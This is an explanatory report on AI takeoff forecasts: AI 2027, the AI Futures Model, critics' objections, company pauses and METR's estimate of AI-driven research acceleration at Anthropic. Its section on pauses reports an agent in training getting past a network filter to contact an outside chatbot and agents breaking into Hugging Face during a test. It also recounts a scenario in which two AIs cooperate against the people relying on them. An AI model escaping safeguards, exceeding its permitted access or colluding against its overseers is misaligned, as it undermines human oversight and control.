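- Research taste keeps improving after it passes the best human's.
- Improvements in taste outrun the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.
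- The company's chips and staff grow fastest in the years before 2030.

### Early coding, slow takeoff

The date of the automated coder depends mostly on how time horizons grow and on the horizon an automated coder needs, while the length of takeoff depends mostly on how quickly research taste improves. If taste improves slowly or levels off near the best human's, the automated coder can still arrive early, but takeoff lasts years because the company has more coding labour than it can use and has to wait for chips.

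A higher β delays both automated research and the takeoff that follows, but it delays takeoff much more. In Kwa's model for METR, raising β to 0.9 moves 99 percent automation only from 2032 to 2034. In the formula for taste, a β of 0.63, twice Lifland's value, makes each doubling take almost three times as long as the last. A forecaster can therefore be fairly pessimistic about diminishing returns and still expect automated research in the early 2030s, but would have little reason to expect superintelligence soon afterwards.

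Kwa's model leaves out two of the five assumptions, superhuman taste and feedback from taste, so it also suggests what progress would look like without them. Even so, software becomes at least a thousand times as efficient by 2035 in most runs, and the company does 300 to 3,000 times as much research. Much of this comes from the growth in chips. Kwa calls the result "clearly transformative AI". A takeoff that is slow by the standard of AI 2027 could still change AI enormously within a decade.

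### Later coding

A slower capability trend delays the automated coder. Kokotajlo preferred to assume that time horizons grow superexponentially, and with his December 2025 settings the automated coder arrived in 2029. Changing only that assumption, to exponential growth, moved it to 2034. But if horizons double about every four months, the faster pace since 2024, it arrives in 2030 even with exponential growth. He wasn't sure it was fair to compare the two growth assumptions this way, since someone who expects exponential growth should probably also choose a different target horizon.

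After 2030, delays tend to lengthen, because companies can't keep adding chips and staff at the present rate. Kwa assumes that staff double every year until 2029 and then grow by 10 percent a year. He assumes that computation grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and twofold in 2030, with the rate falling to 1.25-fold by 2058. His computation figures after 2030 approximate those in the AI Futures Model. A milestone that needs ten times as much computation would take 2.4 years to reach at the first rate and more than ten at the last. In a reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project noted that evidence for later dates might therefore also make a forecast less certain, by spreading the remaining probability over more years.

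Rapidly growing computation speeds up a takeoff that begins in 2028 much more than one that begins in 2040, which strengthens the link between early arrival and fast takeoff.

Kokotajlo nevertheless doubts that later takeoffs would be slower. If AI automates research late, he expects companies to have accumulated vast numbers of chips by then. He also expects the first methods that automate research to use those chips inefficiently, which would leave a lot of room for quick improvement. On this view, later arrival could make takeoff extremely fast.

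The reason for the delay probably determines which effect dominates. If AI lacks one key idea, a company that finds it in 2040 can immediately apply it to all the chips it has built up. If progress is slow because each gain in ability takes a lot of effective compute, the company will already have used its growing stock of chips to reach the automated coder, and the next steps will also take a lot of compute. The model represents the second case better than the first, since it assumes smooth trends and doesn't include a missing idea.

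Kokotajlo suggested that AI systems may still need the ability to keep learning on the job, as people do, and to learn from far less data. He thought they might gain both abilities within a few years, but that they might also be able to automate research without either. A company could instead train much larger versions of present systems on far more varied and longer tasks, update them regularly, and pool what all the copies learn. He expected new paradigms to follow soon after research sped up. If he is wrong, extending the trend in time horizons gives dates that are too early, and nobody can work out the true date from the trend.

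### Why the new model put coding three to five years later

The AI Futures Project got its range of three to five years by comparing the new model with two versions of the old one. With every input set to its median, the new model predicts a superhuman coder in December 2031. The old time-horizon method predicts one in September 2028, 3.25 years earlier, if horizons grow exponentially, and in January 2027, almost five years earlier, if they grow superexponentially. The assumptions match more closely in the second comparison, because horizons also grow superexponentially in the new model's median case.

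The team divided the five years roughly as follows:

| Change to the model | Delay |
|---|---|
| Partial automation speeds up research less | 2 years |
| New parameter estimates, mostly for time horizons | 1 year |
| Slower growth in chips and staff | 1 year |
| Experiments need computation as well as labour | 1 year |

Most of this came from correcting the model, but about 0.6 years came from 80 percent time horizons growing more slowly than Lifland's earlier settings had predicted.

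The largest item concerns the second of the five assumptions. The old model ignored diminishing returns, so if AI permanently doubled the speed of research, software growth also doubled permanently. It also predicted much larger speed-ups than the new model from AI that could do only part of the work. The error in its code caused half of that difference, and an optimistic choice of formula caused the other half.

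The revision weakened the case for 2027 but did not show that partial automation was unimportant. By 10 November 2026, the evidence had shifted back toward 2027. The speed-up that Lifland and colleagues inferred from METR's report was five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. They all now thought the superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development substantially. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had put the chance that it would arrive before 2029 at 50 percent.

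If partial automation speeds up AI research more, a superhuman AI researcher arrives sooner, and some of the parameters behind that speed-up also make takeoff faster. The speed-up seen today is weaker evidence about how far AI's research taste can improve beyond the human range, because people still make many of the research decisions.

### Forecasters who separate the two

In the winter of 2025–26, Lifland expected a later arrival but a faster takeoff than the model gave with his settings. Those settings put the automated coder in late 2030, but his own median was mid-2032, mainly because he expected the model to contain mistakes and thought data might run short. According to the AI Futures Project, his median for TED-AI was January 2035, a year and a half earlier than his settings gave. His two medians were therefore about two and a half years apart, compared with five and a half in the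 model.

He predicted a faster takeoff than the model did because it leaves out AI's help with designing and making chips and with the wider economy. These take longer than software research, but he thought a year might be enough for them to matter. He also expected companies with abundant AI labour to switch to research that needs fewer chips. He put the chance of getting from the automated coder to superintelligence in under three years at 60 percent, up from the model's 43 percent. He raised the chance of under one year only from 26 to 30 percent, so accounting for these omissions mostly shifted probability from takeoffs of over three years to takeoffs of one to three years.

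Halstead dealt with the same omissions in August 2026 by limiting the time from the automated coder to TED-AI. For each run, he picked one of four options with equal probability: a maximum of two, five or ten years, or no maximum. He also thought the model might leave out some unavoidable delays, so he set a minimum of six months in a quarter of the runs.

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety research group Redwood Research, leans towards early automation of coding but later dates for the milestones that follow. He uses a test called parity, proposed by the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra. AI reaches parity in a field when firing everyone who works in it would do less harm than going back to the AI of 2020. In April 2026, his median forecasts were early 2031 for parity in AI research and late 2034 for parity in everything needed to build AI systems and win wars, including mining and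 manufacturing. Cotra's comparable dates were early 2030 and mid-2032, though her second date didn't cover war.

Greenblatt's dates for the automated coder and TED-AI were close to Lifland's at the time, though somewhat earlier for the coder and somewhat later for TED-AI. Kokotajlo expected the automated coder sooner than either of them, with a median of mid-2028 in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

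Greenblatt expected a gap mainly because AI had poor taste and judgement, which were improving much more slowly than its ability to carry out tasks. He suspected that taste came mostly from pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text, and that progress there was two or three times slower than AI progress overall. His own tests were consistent with this. On large software projects whose results were easy to check, AI agents did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work. On an AI research task that involved improving something already well optimised, they made between a few days' and a little over a week's progress. They mostly tried small adjustments and were bad at finding good ideas and deciding which to pursue.

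If coding and taste can advance at such different speeds, the AI Futures Model may link them too closely, and early progress in coding would be weaker evidence for a fast takeoff. P-Zero Research's preliminary results are some evidence against such a large gap between coding and taste. In those results, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 matched human experts in research taste by August 2026, whereas Greenblatt had thought AI was at least several years from matching the top experts. But P-Zero tested taste on problems with checkable answers, where Greenblatt already expected AI to do best, and its human experts may not have been as good as the best researchers at an AI company.

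Greenblatt also expects a shorter gap than the one between his median dates. His median for TED-AI was about three and a half years after his median for parity in AI research, but if parity arrives before 2035, he thinks the median wait for TED-AI is only about 1.75 years. The difference between his medians is larger because, as in AI 2027's takeoff forecast, the possibility of very long delays pushes the later median back.

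He also agrees that shorter timelines go with faster takeoff, and would expect an even shorter wait if parity came in mid-2028. He put the chance of full automation by the end of 2028 at about 26 percent. In a February 2025 interview with the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, he had given a 25 percent chance that AI research would be largely automated within four years. He therefore took the combination of early arrival and fast takeoff seriously, but in April 2026 he thought it less likely than not.

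## Objections from outside the models: slow adoption, detailed stories and deliberate slowing

Greenblatt disagrees with the AI Futures Project about the timing and speed of progress, but he accepts that AI could automate AI research and then improve quickly. Other critics doubt that faster research would change the world so soon, or that a detailed story is a sensible way to forecast. The forecasts also largely leave out the possibility that people will choose to slow AI development.

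### Capability and adoption

Two weeks after *AI 2027* appeared, Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University and Sayash Kapoor published the essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to matter about as much as electricity did. They use "normal" to mean that AI will affect society gradually, as earlier general-purpose technologies did, because people have to put it to use before it can do much good or harm.

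In a July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan described four stages in the development and adoption of AI. Developers first produce more capable models, and companies then build products around them, such as coding agents. Early users learn what the products are good for. Finally, organisations rearrange their work around the technology, which takes longest. When factories switched to electricity, owners who only replaced their steam engines gained little. Factories laid out around the assembly line, which electricity had made possible, took 40 years to develop. Narayanan thinks the last stage has not really started for AI, even in software engineering, and will take decades.

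Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence includes a review of about 50 uses of software to predict what individuals will do, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most relied on decades-old statistical methods. The AI Futures Project, the team behind AI 2027, replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that the most aggressive adopters set the pace, not the most cautious. It cited a study in which 76 percent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions.

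In a later guide on their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor cited a survey in which only about 12 percent of doctors said they asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up one percentage point from the year before. The surveys counted different things, so the two sides can disagree even about how fast people are adopting AI now.

### Whether slow adoption matters inside an AI company

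A software loop needs only one early adopter, the company that builds the AI. The AI Futures Project argues that slow adoption is therefore a much weaker objection. AI companies face little regulation, their staff are unusually good at using AI, and they can start using a new model as soon as it works.

This is a good reply to the argument about adoption. An AI company also has to reorganise its work, but it has thousands of employees rather than a whole economy's workforce, and it can build its own tools. Narayanan estimates that writing and debugging code was only about a third of a software engineer's job, with the rest going to deciding what to build and delivering it. If AI speeds up only that third, Amdahl's law limits the overall speedup to 1.5 times. But much of the remaining work involves understanding customers, fitting software into their systems and maintaining it, and an AI company's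 code for internal experiments needs less of this.

Unreliable AI is a more serious obstacle. Narayanan's team tested models released over about two years and found that their accuracy rose dramatically while their reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. An agent that is right 70 percent of the time might always succeed on the same 70 percent of tasks, or it might fail unpredictably on any task. A company can let the first agent work unsupervised on the tasks it can do, but somebody has to check everything the second one produces. AI researchers can work around this when a program can check the result, but less easily when they are choosing which experiments to run.

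Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that more researchers would bring as many new ideas as the forecasters expect. They argue that AI researchers crowd around popular ideas, and that this led the field to neglect neural networks for decades. They cite a study of over a billion citations in 241 subjects, which found that new ideas have more trouble breaking through in fields that publish more papers. A million automated researchers trained in similar ways might make this worse. The AI Futures Project accepts that conformity is a risk. It would mean a lower λ in the growth equation, so this objection is about the value of a parameter that the forecasters already have to estimate.

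Their main objection to a fast takeoff is that self-improvement can't remove obstacles outside the AI system. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* points out that AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's game-playing program, became better at chess than any human after three hours of playing against itself. Self-driving cars took two decades because each version had to be tested on real roads. In Cotra and Narayanan's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Ajeya Cotra says progress in such cases can be slow because developers have to wait for data and people may not want to be test subjects while a system still makes mistakes.

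The AI Futures Project replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months of irregular practice. If AI could learn as much from each hour on the road as people do, it would need far fewer hours, and there is no obvious reason it couldn't learn even more efficiently than people. This argument works well for driving but less well for medicine. Narayanan notes that clinical trials often need thousands of people and take 10 to 15 years. An AI that learned more from each patient might need fewer patients, but it would still have to wait to see whether they recovered.

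Like a shortage of data, outside obstacles would mostly delay the end of takeoff and the later effects of superintelligence, not the early gains in AI research. Narayanan said in July 2026 that companies could achieve recursive self-improvement in the lab, although he thought this might amount to automatically testing many small changes and keeping the ones that worked. He thought that replacing the creativity of all the world's AI researchers, a much larger achievement, was still a long way off.

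The two sides have agreed on what would count against the normal-technology view. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk in November 2025, defines strong AGI as AI that can learn, adapt and work independently at least as well as top humans. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that if companies develop and deploy it within a decade, their view will have failed or stopped being useful. They expect building it to require a slow process of learning from the real world. They wrote in their earlier guide that they were more likely to be wrong if somebody achieved recursive self-improvement.

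### How likely a detailed story can be

AI 2027 includes the theft of a model, a leaked memo and a 6–4 vote, among dozens of other events. Each added event can only lower the chance that the whole story happens. Yet people often find a detailed story more believable than a vague one, a mistake that psychologists call the conjunction fallacy.

Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a forecaster gives a 12 percent chance to automated research arriving in 2027 and leading to superintelligence within a year. The story then adds ten details, and the forecaster gives each one a 70 percent chance, assuming that everything before it has happened. The chance of the whole story is:

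0.12 × 0.70¹⁰ ≈ 0.34 percent

That is about 1 in 300, so events are very unlikely to follow the whole plot. But the chance of the two main events is still 12 percent. If Chinese spies never steal a model, the plot is wrong, but automated AI research could still speed up AI progress. A month-by-month story in which AI progresses slowly until 2040 would be just as improbable, and its improbability wouldn't be evidence against slow progress.

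The objection is stronger against the assumptions that a fast takeoff requires. The AI Futures Model suggests five that must hold for AI to both arrive early and take off fast, including that AI's research taste keeps improving beyond the best human's. If each has a 70 percent chance given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true is 17 percent. At 90 percent each, it is 59 percent. But a forecaster can't estimate the five probabilities separately and then multiply them, because evidence that one assumption is true often makes another more likely.

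### Equations and the appearance of rigour

The cognitive scientist and AI critic Gary Marcus, in *The "AI 2027" Scenario*, called the scenario "undeniably vivid", compared some of its flourishes to a thriller and remarked on its fancy graphs. The newsletter Future Scouting & Innovation, in *The methodological limits of the AI 2027 forecast #54*, argued that the scenario presents speculative fiction as rigorous analysis. According to a summary on Longterm Wiki, critics including Marcus and titotal thought the scenario lacked a proper probabilistic framework.

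That last criticism goes too far, because the supplements to AI 2027 give ranges for the dates and simulate how they combine, although they don't give a probability for the plot. The complaint about rigour is fairer. Many of the inputs come from intuition or from surveys of a few friends, and running the simulation thousands of times doesn't make them more accurate. Readers who see only the resulting smooth curve can't tell how much of it is based on data.

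But the equations also make the forecast easier to criticise. titotal could find flaws in the timeline model because Lifland and Jurkovic had written down their assumptions and published the code. If they had only said that 2027 seemed plausible, nobody could have worked out which assumption to change or how much that would move the date.

Alexander has defended concrete scenarios in a similar way. He said the AI 2027 team wanted its story to be detailed enough that people would call it totally wrong and write their own. Lunt, who thought AI 2027 was way off, quotes this remark in *My AI Predictions for 2027*, which gives his own predictions for that year. The AI Futures Project also offered $2,500 for a good alternative scenario and at least $250 to anyone who changed its mind on an important forecast. Kokotajlo introduced AI 2027 as "highly uncertain" and hoped only that it would "rhyme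 with reality".

The team has also run more than 30 versions of a four-hour exercise in which 8 to 14 people play out events from April 2027 onwards. Most games ended with superintelligence but otherwise varied widely. Sometimes governments left the leading company in charge, sometimes somebody invaded Taiwan, and a few games ended in world war. The games are useful for exploring how people might react, but they are poor evidence that takeoff will be fast, because the AI Futures Project designed the exercise and each game begins after a company has built a superhuman coder.

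Narayanan and Kapoor decline to write a rival scenario. When people from the AI 2027 team ask them what 2027 will look like, they answer that it will be much like 2025. This avoids false precision, but it gives other people fewer statements to check. *Advanced AI possible futures*, by the European think tank CFG, instead presents five scenarios that vary in whether automated research makes AI progress fast and whether one developer dominates. Each scenario has two possible endings, and a reader who sees all ten side by side is less likely to mistake any one of them for a prediction.

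### Defenders and rivals during takeoff

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, published a response in July 2025, which Kokotajlo reposted with comments as *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025). Buterin thought the scenario understated how much everyone else's capabilities would improve once AI progress sped up. For example, if AI makes it easier to design biological weapons, it should also help detect new diseases and protect people from them.

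How much this helps depends partly on whether other groups can keep up with the leading AI company. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Buterin said that the relative power of AIs stays the same when they all grow exponentially, but that a small lead gets larger when growth is faster than exponential.

In AI 2027, the Chinese company DeepCent is two months behind OpenBrain in August 2027, a gap that would matter little at the normal pace of research. But OpenBrain's multiplier rises from 10 in June to 25 in August, so in those two months it makes between 20 and 50 months of progress at the human pace. If the multiplier had stayed at 3, it would have made only six months of progress. Buterin's objection is therefore strongest if takeoff is slow, because if takeoff is as fast as AI 2027 supposes, a rival two months behind can be far behind in ability.

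Slow adoption can also delay defences. In a May 2026 essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that attackers don't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI, while a hospital or water company that wants better protection often does. They still prefer to strengthen defences across society, because they think rivals can match the best AI systems within months and that restrictions meant to keep dangerous abilities away from everyone would constantly erode.

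In AI 2027's race ending, the two most capable AIs, one American and one Chinese, cooperate against the people who rely on them. Better defences would help only if people could run them without trusting those AIs. Buterin's objection is more relevant to whether people survive a takeoff than to how long it lasts, because a world with many capable, independent defenders could have the same intelligence explosion but a different ending.

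### A forecast that assumes nobody slows down

Lifland and colleagues said in November 2026 that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, by which they meant if no one deliberately slowed development substantially. Readers can easily overlook that condition. Suppose a forecaster gives a 70 percent chance of arrival in 2027 without such a slowdown and a 10 percent chance with one. If the chance of a slowdown is 30 percent, the overall chance of arrival in 2027 is 52 percent.

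Some AI developers say they would welcome a slowdown. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warned that full recursive self-improvement might increase the risk of people losing control of AI. According to mtslive's *6/4* (2026), the company thought slowing development would likely be good if there were an effective way to do it. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark agreed but noted that there was no coordinated global slowdown. Techzine's *Anthropic's AI fearmongering isn't what it appears to be* (2026) called the company's proposal for an option to slow or pause "completely untenable".

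Over the next few months, both Anthropic and OpenAI paused some of their training. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI then spent two weeks with part of its latest models' reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) paused. It delayed its largest planned such run until 28 August, according to *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

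OpenAI went further in late September. The Press Trust of India reported that an agent in training had got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI said it would pause all other training and testing of its most capable models, and their use of tools, until it was confident in additional safeguards. Reuters reported that it had also shelved the planned October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

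### Whether the pauses changed the pace

The evidence up to early November 2026 doesn't show that the pauses slowed AI progress overall. An effect would be hard to see so soon, because companies had done most of the training for their September models earlier. The AI Futures Project shortened its timelines in November because of new evidence about how much AI was helping with research, so that change is little evidence of how much the pauses slowed progress.

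The August pauses were probably too short and too narrow to matter much. Even if OpenAI had stopped all its research for two weeks, it would have lost about 4 percent of a year, and its competitors could have carried on. The September pause could matter more because it had no fixed end and covered the use of tools. AI agents need tools to write code and run experiments, so a company that stops its best models from using them also interrupts its automated AI research. Shelving a public release slows research much less, because the company can keep using the model internally, as OpenBrain does with Agent-2.

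A pause of a given length would mean losing more progress if it came later in a takeoff. At the speed-up of 1.7 that Lifland and colleagues inferred in November, a company that stopped completely for two weeks would lose a little over three weeks of progress at the historical pace. At Agent-4's multiplier of 50, it would lose almost two years of algorithmic progress. The company would then have much more to gain by stopping to check its AI's goals, but it would also fear falling further behind a competitor that kept going.

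### Who could agree to slow down

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a way to reduce that fear in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026. He called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, for the industry to coordinate its pace, and for countries to cooperate. Anthropic committed to the first of these without waiting for others, and the news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Evaluators could help each company check whether its competitors were keeping an agreement, but they wouldn't slow anyone down by themselves.

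The US government showed little interest in making companies slow down. On 29 September, the Associated Press reported that President Trump had vowed never to "stifle" AI. That day, he and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors, which had no legal force. According to the US account in Axios, the United States and China had agreed a few days earlier to hold talks on superintelligence and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. As of early October, neither agreement limited how fast a company could improve its AI.

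*AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, describes a much stronger agreement. The team presents it as a recommendation, and Alexander called it a wish list in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040 through a deal that bans runaway intelligence explosions and lets each side verify the other's compliance.

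The ten extra years give researchers time to work on controlling AI and governments time to spread its power more widely. The slowdown wouldn't feel like a halt to most people. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the economy roughly doubles every year during this period, and only 8 percent of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s.

Plan A therefore depends on political choices that neither government had made by early October 2026. One reader of the announcement argued that politicians who believed in superintelligence would be more likely to take over the AI companies than to leave them private. The plan also has to start before automated research becomes very fast. If the two governments took a year to negotiate, they might reach a deal in time under a five-year takeoff, but under AI 2027's schedule superintelligence would arrive before they finished.

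## What has been measured inside AI companies

The time governments would have to negotiate a slowdown depends partly on how much AI already speeds up AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, draws on internal data that almost nobody outside the company had seen. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

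Four quantities are easily confused. The share of code that AI writes is the easiest to measure, but it is a weak indicator of speed. Coding uplift is how much faster engineers work with AI. The speed of research, which METR tried to estimate, is how quickly the models get better. Self-sustaining acceleration is progress that would keep speeding up even if the company added no people or chips.

| Quantity | Latest figure for Anthropic | Origin of the figure |
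|---|---|---|
| Share of new code that Claude writes | Over 80% in May 2026 | Self-reported by the company |
| Productivity of staff using the best internal model | About 12 times as high as without AI | Self-reported by staff |
| Speed of research | About twice the earlier rate in October 2026 | Independent estimate from the company's data |
| Self-sustaining acceleration | No measurement | |

### Code and productivity

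Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that Claude writes 80 percent of the company's code, up from the low single digits before February 2025. That share could rise without any increase in output if Claude only writes code that engineers would otherwise have written themselves. The amount of code is more informative, and Anthropic also reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024.

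In a METR note, Kwa (2026) estimated how much an eightfold increase in code output raises researchers' productivity. He assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, and found that productivity more than doubled in every standard economic model he used. In one common model, for example, it rises by a factor of 8^s, where s is the share of their time that researchers spend coding. Productivity doubles if s is a third and rises 2.8-fold if s is a half. The true gain is smaller if AI writes longer or worse code than people do. Kwa noted that others at METR disagreed with him, and that Claude had checked the mathematics but no other person had.

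METR's independent trials found much less uplift, though they used older tools and took place outside the AI companies. In the early 2025 trial, AI made experienced open-source programmers take 19 percent longer. The later study estimated an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which was not clearly different from no effect, though METR considered the estimate too low. METR also warned that programmers' own estimates of their speed could be quite unreliable.

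The twelvefold figure is an estimate of this kind. It comes from interviews and informal polls on the company's Slack, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Staff had reported half that figure a few months earlier, when they were using Claude Mythos 5.

In May 2026, METR criticised Anthropic for relying on a similar survey in its February risk report. The sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and the framing may have influenced the answers. The rise from about 6 to 12 is better evidence than the 12 alone, because staff who exaggerate by the same proportion each time would still report the right relative change. This holds only if the same kinds of people answered both times.

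### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR therefore needed evidence that didn't depend on how productive people felt. From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied test scores for unreleased models, the computation used for training, staff numbers, spending on AI agents, and records of how efficient the company's algorithms had become. They also worked closely with two Anthropic researchers who specialised in measuring how much AI sped up the company's work.

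This access had limits. The interviews excluded some especially sensitive topics, and Anthropic withheld a small amount of relevant data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable.

METR took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. One member of the team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work. METR acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised the redactions.

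### A steeper line since October 2025

METR's main public evidence is a set of scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8).

Much of the case for a lasting change comes from models that the public can't use. Anthropic gave METR scores for three unreleased models, which finished training in July, August–September and September–October. With these models included, the estimate rises from about 1.7 to 1.9, and one can no longer argue that Claude Mythos was a single jump and that progress otherwise continued at its old rate. The blogger thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who saw only the released models could make that argument.

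The dates also suggest that Anthropic's pause of its riskier training environments didn't stop work on its best systems, since it finished the last two of these models around or after the weeks of the pause. The dates don't show the generation time, though, because a company can train several models at once.

The figure of 1.9 is less certain than its confidence interval suggests. METR got estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 when it analysed the scores in other reasonable ways. When it included models from all developers, it got 1.4. One possible explanation for the difference is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. Another is that other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

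METR estimates an overall pace of about 2, based partly on evidence it could not publish, and would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3. Most, but not all, of the METR staff on the project agreed. They had reason to be cautious, because diminishing returns and the dependence on computation make a large acceleration hard to achieve. METR would have expected such an acceleration to require a notable increase in some other input.

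The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, for which a test can have a clear right answer. AI companies can also train models by trial and error most easily on these tasks. If progress on vaguer work, such as deciding what to investigate, has sped up less, AECI overstates the overall acceleration. METR also considered that AECI might understate it, because models have sometimes become more useful in practice than the growth in AECI indicated.

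### How much of the speed-up AI caused

METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration in October 2026. This estimate matters a great deal for forecasting a software intelligence explosion, but it is hard to check because nobody can compare Anthropic with an identical company that doesn't use Claude. METR instead had to consider what else could have caused the change.

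It was confident that the growth of training computation had not sped up. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that extra hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it lasted so long. METR thought that causes other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, and that AI's share had grown since.

If the effects of the causes multiply, AI's 80 percent share of a twofold speed-up is 2^0.8, or about 1.74, and the other causes contribute a factor of about 1.15. AI's factor is close to the speed-up of 1.7 that Lifland and colleagues used in their November forecasts. With the same 80 percent share, METR's range of 1.3 to 3 for the total speed-up implies a range of 1.2 to 2.4 for AI's part. If AI caused only half of a twofold speed-up, its part would be about 1.4.

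Lifland and colleagues stress that speeding up all AI progress by 1.7 times is a much bigger achievement than making employees 1.7 times as productive. The difference can be estimated using other forecasters' assumptions. Davidson and Houlden assume that software accounts for about half of AI progress, so if AI hasn't sped up the other half, software has to improve 2.4 times as fast to reach 1.7 overall. If labour and computation have equal weight, σ is 1, and λ is 0.6 to allow for duplicated work, staff would have to be more than 18 times as productive.

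That is more than even Anthropic's staff claim. Either METR's estimate of AI's contribution is too high, or these assumptions understate what extra labour can achieve. The second possibility would make a fast takeoff more likely, because a shortage of chips would then slow research less than many forecasters assume.

METR saw no sign that algorithms, data or computation for training and experiments would be limited enough to prevent further progress in the next 12 months. But it was not confident in this conclusion, because its view of these bottlenecks changed several times as Anthropic supplied more detail. Readers can't assess the conclusion because Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the public version.

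### The redactions and the replies

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove anything that was not already public. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and forecasts for future models. METR could only disclose the removals and describe the missing material in general terms. It said the public therefore had to rely on METR's judgement more than would be ideal.

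Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, replied the same day in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, though it was hard to say exactly how much. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks.

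McCandlish's argument is reasonable for withholding a training method but weaker for a summary figure, such as how quickly algorithms have improved, because competitors would learn little from it about how to improve their own. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public later that month, so it had commercial reasons to control what it disclosed.

Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, objects that the public got METR's verdict without the evidence behind it. thezvi is more inclined to trust the verdict and thinks METR is implying that the hidden evidence makes a stronger case than the published scores. METR's own description gives less support for that reading, since it said that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to fit it together.

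### Whether Anthropic's own findings conflict with METR's

Anthropic said in its August risk report that AI was speeding up its work substantially, but by less than a factor of 2. In September it still reported no sustained twofold acceleration caused by AI.

These statements are closer to METR's estimate than they seem. METR's factor of 2 includes every cause, and the part it attributes to AI, about 1.7 or 1.8, is also below 2. METR's estimate is also for October, when Anthropic had better internal models than it did when it wrote the August report.

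The more serious disagreement is about how Anthropic presented the August result. Brinsa reports that in the private version of the report, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly be above 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

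A factor of 2 matters because Anthropic uses it as a threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes the threshold as met when overall progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI automation is plausibly the reason. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be closely monitoring its own AI development.

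Under this wording, a company whose progress has doubled can meet the threshold even if a fifth of the acceleration has causes other than AI. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the hidden evidence. She concluded from the public report that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic wrote in the filing for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

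METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its models of 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

The dispute over the threshold also depends partly on the choice of baseline. METR compared recent progress with the rate from March 2024 to October 2025, and it acknowledged that Anthropic's early progress may have been unusually slow. If Anthropic's fastest sustained rate before AI began to help was 20 percent higher than METR's baseline, a 1.9-fold acceleration would fall to about 1.6-fold.

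### How much of the research AI leads

Anthropic has also estimated the share of its AI research that Claude "leads" under human supervision. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, it reported that this share rose from under 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August. The figures are self-reported, and Anthropic used its own models to rate the work.

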